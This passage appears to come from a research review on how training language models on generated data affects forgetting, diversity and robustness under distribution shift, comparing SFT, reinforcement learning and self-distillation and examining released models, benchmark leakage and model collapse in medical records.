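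Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a model only on correct answers sampled from its current version, without penalties. It retained its older skills about as well as with full reinforcement learning. Adding penalties to training on outside answers gave results much like those of SFT. Sampling from the model itself, rather than penalising wrong answers, therefore preserved the older skills.

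With suitable data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can match reinforcement learning. When a model was fine-tuned on answers from a copy trained with reinforcement learning, it learned and forgot roughly as much as that copy. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise divergence did even better than reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter model or the student model before training. SFT on the student's initial answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because those answers became out of date as the student changed. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting, and takes less computation than collecting them at every step.

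Chen and colleagues illustrated the cause with a simulated model made of bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. SFT fits the model to samples from a target, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model's own samples. By the time SFT-style training had learned the new task, the overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.12, whereas training on the model's own samples left the old peak almost intact. When the model had only one peak, SFT-style training did less damage, reducing the overlap by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for training on the model's own samples. The advantage of training on the model's own samples therefore depends on the model being able to change one behaviour without changing another, which is plausible for a large language model.

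Retaining old skills is a limited form of robustness. The benchmarks in these studies test abilities the model already had, so a good score does not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of input.

### Self-distillation

Many tasks have no automatic check for a correct answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that self-distillation can use on-policy data without such a check. The model answers a question unaided. A copy of the model that can also see an expert's answer then gives probabilities for each next word, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

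The researchers used self-distillation to teach a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Some test questions asked about the facts directly, and others required the model to use them indirectly, for example by naming countries that needed humanitarian aid in 2025. SFT on questions and answers scored 80% on both kinds. Self-distillation scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, so its advantage was larger under the shift to indirect questions.

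In a test of tool use, SFT on fixed answers from the same assisted copy did worse than self-distillation, so the quality of the teacher cannot account for the whole benefit. But self-distillation needs a model that can make good use of an example. On science questions, it scored below SFT when the model had three billion parameters, but four points above it at seven billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, and the model sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text.

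*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, whose teacher has access to feedback on the model's attempt. The paper reported that SDPO caused less forgetting than SFT on the same teacher's answers, and balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in succession. With a fixed teacher, SDPO first raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, well above GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and the tool-use score had dropped from an original 48.9% to 9.9%. With a teacher that changed quickly, performance fell almost to zero after the third subject. GRPO ended with higher scores than the original model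 in every category.

On-policy data is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. Both methods used the model's own answers, but SDPO also set a target for every word, so training could repeatedly reinforce the teacher's mistakes and stylistic habits. The losses were largest on tasks moderately similar to the training task. After SDPO training on mathematics alone, for example, scores fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on graduate-level science and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles, while tool use and programming improved slightly. A developer who tested only very similar and very different tasks could miss these losses.

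### Lost variety and narrow tasks

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model actually produces. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score of attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none scores above the average, so training reinforces none of them. Training may therefore make common methods more reliable while rare ones disappear.

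Researchers look for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one question in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 50% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 25%, but the average chance of solving a question at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%. If an unfamiliar problem requires the method that used to solve the second question, the model has become less robust despite its better test score.

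*Progress or Regress?* reported that repeated training on checked answers raised accuracy but reduced diversity. This combination is not inevitable, since Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that the gains from self-distillation persisted at every value of k up to 128. Their finding may not apply to reinforcement learning, which has a different objective.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very simple language model that can solve each question by K methods. It proves that reinforcement learning teaches the model all K methods about equally well. After SFT, the model answers at most half of the shifted questions correctly if those questions require only methods that each make up 1/K or less of the training answers. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among the methods. Real models usually have preferences, so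 the result does not show that reinforcement learning would keep their rare methods.

Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks can also have side effects, although they were mostly small in experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. After GRPO training on science alone, six of ten benchmark scores fell, none by more than 1.3 points. After training on tool use alone, the logic score fell from 81.6% to 77.4%, while mathematics improved. These experiments tested transfer between subjects, so they do not show how well the model handles altered versions of its training task.

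### Who wrote, who checked and what varied

Hou and colleagues also tried to make the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning fairer. SFT typically uses one correct answer per question, whereas their reinforcement learning used eight attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8.

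Their results, together with those of Ren and Lin, allow some fairly direct comparisons:

| What changed | What stayed much the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers: Qwen3-14B, or a copy of the student after reinforcement learning | Mathematics questions, a check for correct answers and one answer per question | Action-planning score of 45.3 with Qwen3-14B and 58.0 with the copy |
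| Quality of short mathematics solutions: a lower-quality collection, or checked solutions from Qwen3-32B | Starting model, subject and training schedule | Programming score of 20.4% with the lower-quality solutions and 40.3% with the checked ones |
| Instructions: fixed or random names for moves | Puzzles and the search program that solved them | Success with mixed symbols of 0% with fixed names and 84% with random ones |

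The copy's answers were better training data partly because they resembled what the student would write. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the student scored 1.1 after SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B and 19.4 after SFT on answers from the copy. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 1.1 is far below chance and probably reflects a problem with answer format as well as lost knowledge.

More answers per question also helped. SFT with about 39,000 correct answers did almost as well on general reasoning as reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match all the answers reinforcement learning had used, closed the gap. With the same total number of answers, a mixture of 90% from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than reinforcement learning. The developer still needs reinforcement learning to create the copy in the first place.

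Larger training sets probably helped by including rarer methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138 methods. Models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. This agrees with Jung and colleagues' finding that varied reasoning predicts better performance on unfamiliar tests. Hou and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that the rare methods caused the improvement, because the larger sets also contained more training examples of every other kind.

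Checking the final answer is only a rough way to measure the quality of training text. A capable model's failed attempt may still contain many correct steps, and a model can learn little from a poorly written solution even when its result is correct. This may explain why training on wrong answers can help while training on low-quality solutions does harm.

Prompts can also vary in either their subject matter or their instructions. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. Its graduate-level science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, although its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. The model learned useful habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, despite the narrow subject matter. In the Sokoban experiments, by contrast, the instructions never changed, and the model learned to ignore them. Developers can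 easily vary instructions with a program, even when they have only one kind of task.

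## Observation of released models and deployed uses

Experiments can isolate the effect of generated data, but mostly in small models. Released systems are larger and are used by real people, but their makers did not build them to measure that effect.

### How much generated text released models contain

A few developers publish enough detail to estimate the share of generated text in a released model's training data. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, an early small model from Microsoft. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the full training data mixture for a successor with 14 billion parameters. More recent disclosures include *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*.

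| Model | Generated text disclosed | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | All but 6 billion tokens of a collection of about 27 billion | 78% of the collection |
| Phi-4 | 40% synthetic documents, 15% rewritten web pages and part of the code | At least 55% of training |
| Trinity Large | Over 8 trillion tokens, for a mixture of 20 trillion | About 40%, if all of it went in once |
| K2-Horizon | About 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens | About 45%, apparently without rephrased web pages |
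| Motif 3 | About 70% from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, which is partly generated | Not disclosed |

The share of generated data in a training set depends on whether repeats are counted. Phi-4's developers trained the model on the synthetic documents almost 14 times and on ordinary web pages about once. The two generated categories therefore made up 55% of training tokens with repeats included, but only about 18% of distinct tokens.

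K2-Horizon's figure of 10 trillion synthetic tokens out of 22 trillion probably omits some synthetic text. It matches the combined 45% share of four categories of mostly generated reasoning, instructions and essays in the mixture from which the developers derived the final one. But the "web" category also contains Nvidia's rephrased pages, and about three quarters of the text the developers kept from that source is synthetic. The true share could therefore be well above 45%.

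Different models are also trained on the same generated text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used a Qwen model to rephrase pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. K2-Horizon's developers list this set among their sources, and Motif 3's developers used every public part of the Nemotron collection. Any pattern in that Qwen model's writing, such as a frequent way of opening a paragraph, could therefore turn up in models from several companies. If two of these models fail on the same inputs, that is weaker evidence of a general problem than two independent failures would be.

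### Weaknesses that developers report

Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name, which they attribute to the model's size. Their experiments suggest that the data also contributed, since models trained only on synthetic text did worse on knowledge-heavy tests and hallucinated more. A 13-billion-parameter model trained without any web pages scored 14.8 points lower than its predecessor on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but 12.1 points higher on a programming test. When half of its training text consisted of rewritten web pages, the deficit on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points.

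A second set of runs gives a fairer comparison, because the models had the same size and amount of training. Abdin and colleagues varied three quarters of the training text and kept the rest fixed. A model with both synthetic text and filtered web pages in that portion scored 9.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one with only synthetic text there, but 4.7 points lower on competition mathematics. The TriviaQA result agrees with the controlled pretraining experiments, in which rare facts were among the first to disappear from generated text.

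Phi-4 also has trouble following detailed instructions about format. It scored 63.0 on IFEval, against 78.7 for a Qwen model of the same size. Its developers attribute this partly to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and they expect targeted synthetic data to help. If they are right, the problem is a gap in coverage rather than a general defect of generated text. Nvidia filled a similar gap in law. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding synthetic legal datasets to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average on a stand-in for LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7.

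Other low scores do not come from pretraining data. An earlier version of Phi-4 scored 86.1 on DROP, a reading test, but the score fell to 75.5 after a round of training on preferred and rejected answers.

The clearest case of a released model failing outside its sources comes from the Pleias models in *It's All Training*, which learned only from text generated from a known list of articles. The developers asked their largest model what it knew about 500 subjects from the list, then about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not on it. They gave the same prompts to OLMoE, a model trained on web text that uses about as many parameters for each token. Precision here is the share of checkable claims that agreed with Wikipedia:

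| | Pleias model | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on listed subjects | 82% | 83% |
| Precision on other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Declined to answer about other subjects | 67% | 7% |

The two models did equally well on listed subjects, but relative robustness was about 76% for the Pleias model and 98% for OLMoE. The Pleias model is therefore brittle under this shift, in the sense used here. However, it declined two thirds of the questions, which reduces the harm. Its training data included many examples of refusing or hedging.

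But the shift differed between the two models. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens, which probably covered many of the 600 subjects, while the Pleias model trained on only 50 billion and, by design, saw no article on any of them. A model trained on the original human-written articles would presumably have failed too.

### Fresh versions of a known test

A model's score on a well-known test is misleading if the model does worse on new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this for GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

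The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. The researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers in the two sets. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

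| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 |
| Phi-3-medium, long-context version | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Phi-3-medium, standard version | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

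(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

Almost every model in the Phi family, which is known for its generated training data, did worse on the new problems. The table gives reasons to doubt that these drops show brittleness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not known for such data, dropped as much as phi-2. Two versions of the same Phi-3 model dropped by 4.4 and 2.0 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Phi-2 also kept 89% of its accuracy and still solved half of the new problems, which it could not have done by memory alone.

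Leaked test questions can produce the same drop in a model that was never trained on generated text. Zhang and colleagues tested for leaks by measuring how likely each model was to produce the GSM8K questions word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to show larger drops, but the relationship was only moderate. The Llemma models showed hardly any drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with rewards for correct intermediate steps, dropped by 7.2 points although it was not especially likely to produce the questions. The researchers suspect that the synthetic data behind its rewards contained information about the solutions. If so, the generated data would have caused the drop by leaking test information, not by lacking diversity.

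GSM1k has lost most of its value for new models. Its makers promised to publish it by June 2025, and the best models were already scoring above 90% in 2024. Among its successors, LiveBench adds new questions every month, drawn from recent news and research papers, and OKBench generates them from Wikipedia on demand, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). Phi-4 scored 47.6 on LiveBench, and the Qwen model of the same size scored 46.6.

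Abdin and colleagues also tested Phi-4 on American school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had collected their training data and fixed every training choice. Phi-4 outscored models of its size and some much larger ones, though the comparison excluded models that write long chains of reasoning. In mathematics, at least, a training mixture that was more than half machine-generated did not stop a model from solving new problems. This was a mild distribution shift, however, because new contest problems resemble old ones.

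Another approach is to change an existing benchmark so that memorisation does not help. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) kept the GSM8K problems but redefined the arithmetic operators. Across four small models, a test for memorised text flagged 21% to 78% of the original problems and none of the altered ones. The paper concludes that the original text must have leaked. This is likely, but the new definitions also changed the text, which could have affected the test's results.

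*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leaks of test questions into training data have recently become much more common, in both pretrained base models and post-training. K2-Horizon's developers removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with their tests, but acknowledge that their filter cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

### Unfamiliar games

Leading models now do well on some tasks designed to be unlike anything in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games whose rules and goals players have to work out by trying things. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the games were released, describes them as never-before-seen environments that require exploration, planning and memory.

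When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

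OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they use generated data, but they do not give amounts, and their disclosures cover slightly different models from these. The high scores on unfamiliar games are evidence against the claim that such data makes models brittle in general, because brittle models would be very unlikely to achieve them. The scores do not rule out weaknesses in other areas, such as obscure facts or dialect, and nobody knows how the same models would have scored with less generated data.

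Astra's scores on the two setups differ by 29.7 points, even though the model was the same in both. That is more than three times the difference between Astra and Fable on the standard setup, and comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard one would reverse their ranking. The gap could be a form of brittleness, if Astra copes badly with an interface it was not trained on. K2-Horizon's developers found that their largest model had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools), and they trained it further to fix this. But an adapted setup might also simply give a model more help.

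*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, then averaging over levels and environments. A model could finish every game and still lose many points by exploring inefficiently, so Astra's score of 70.3% does not mean that it failed 30% of the games.

The models are newer, which may explain the rise since March, but developers could also have trained on similar games, including generated ones, once the format was public. If they trained on generated games, the rise would be an example of generated data widening coverage, and the games would no longer be such a large shift from the training data. Outsiders don't know what the training data was, so they can't tell what caused the rise.

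### AI-written text in medical records

Models trained on hospital records could plausibly be damaged by accident, because software drafts clinical notes, the notes stay in the records, and developers later train on those records. In 2024, 31.5% of American hospitals used generative AI in clinical work, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. In that study, rare findings vanished from generated reports.

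Researchers simulated repeated training on machine-generated text. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the much newer Qwen3-8B on real medical text, including 216,307 radiology reports. Each later generation started again from the original model and trained only on its predecessor's output. Restarting ruled out the possibility that the models got worse merely from too much training.

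By the fourth generation after the original, the generated radiology reports used about 200 different words, down from 12,078, and 95% followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample. In another experiment, perplexity on real clinical notes rose from 17 to 787. The later models had trained only on generated notes, so this was a test under distribution shift. Meanwhile, the models grew more confident about their own output, so they would have appeared to improve if a hospital had tested them on similar generated text.

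Generated notes about glaucoma patients degraded differently. Their vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the added vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who monitored only word diversity would have thought the data was improving.

The experiment is a warning, but it tested an extreme case in which every generation replaced all the human text. In practice, hospitals keep their old notes, and doctors correct many of the drafts that software writes. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity, but generating more text did not. The share of hospitals that use generative AI is also a poor measure of the share of sentences in their records that AI wrote. The study does not show that any hospital's diagnostic system has deteriorated.

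### Simulated and real users

Developers also train models in conversation with other models that play the user, because real users are slow and expensive. Conditions change when real people replace the simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) divides the possible problems into two groups. Simulated users may behave differently from people, for example by being more polite or revealing more information in each message. Automatic scoring may also disagree with people about whether a task succeeded or how pleasant the exchange was. The paper is about testing AI agents, so its framework identifies what could go wrong in training but does not measure it.

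K2-Horizon's training data includes an unusual simulated user. Its developers generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues in which one copy of a language model acted as a student solving mathematics problems and another acted as the teacher. The teacher's messages appear as the user's in the training documents, but the teacher had the correct answer, which people who ask for help rarely have. The problems were among the hardest in the collection, yet the teacher accepted the first attempt in roughly 50% to 80% of dialogues, so a typical dialogue had only one attempt and no correction. The developers obtained longer exchanges by making the teacher reason less, but did not check whether the extra turns came from the student's mistakes or from the teacher failing to recognise correct answers.

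A model trained on dialogues with simulated users might depend on its users to know when it is wrong. To test this, researchers would need to train one copy of a model with simulated users and another with real ones, then have people use both for the same tasks. None of these sources reports such a comparison, so the suspicion that models trained with simulated users are brittle is reasonable but not supported by field data.

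Developers also use simulated users in safety tests. For Phi-4, GPT-4o played the user in conversations designed to draw out harmful answers, then graded the replies. Microsoft also had human testers attack the model, and in two weeks they found several risky behaviours, which further training addressed. A model that scores well against a simulated attacker therefore still needs testing by people.

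### What observation can establish

A single released model can disprove a general claim. Phi-4's contest results, for example, show that training mostly on generated text does not always prevent a model from solving new problems. Observation can also reveal a weakness that matters to users whatever its cause, such as Phi-4's trouble with formatting instructions. Finding the cause is much harder when two models differ in size, sources, filters and post-training as well as in their share of generated text.

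Even full disclosure has limited value for studying the effects of generated training data. K2-Horizon's developers have released models, training data and 380 checkpoints, but four of the six models share the same training mixture. Comparing those four can show the effects of size and design, but not the effect of the share of generated text.

Researchers could vary the share of generated data by retraining small models on different mixtures, but the results may not carry over to large models. The K2-Horizon team compared two mixtures containing reasoning, instructions and essays that were mostly machine-generated. This material made up about 45% of the first mixture and 62% of the second. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the second mixture did better, averaging 40.5 on 13 benchmarks against 36.6 for the first. For models with 31 billion parameters, the team's formulas predicted that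 the first would do better, with 57.4 against 55.1. The team built its large models on the first mixture, so it did not test the prediction for the second. The benchmarks were also ordinary ones, with no stated distribution shift.

A list of the sources used to generate the training data may be the most useful thing a developer can disclose. Pleias could find 600 subjects outside its model's training data because it knew exactly which articles the generator had used. For most released models, outsiders cannot tell which questions would be unfamiliar to the model.
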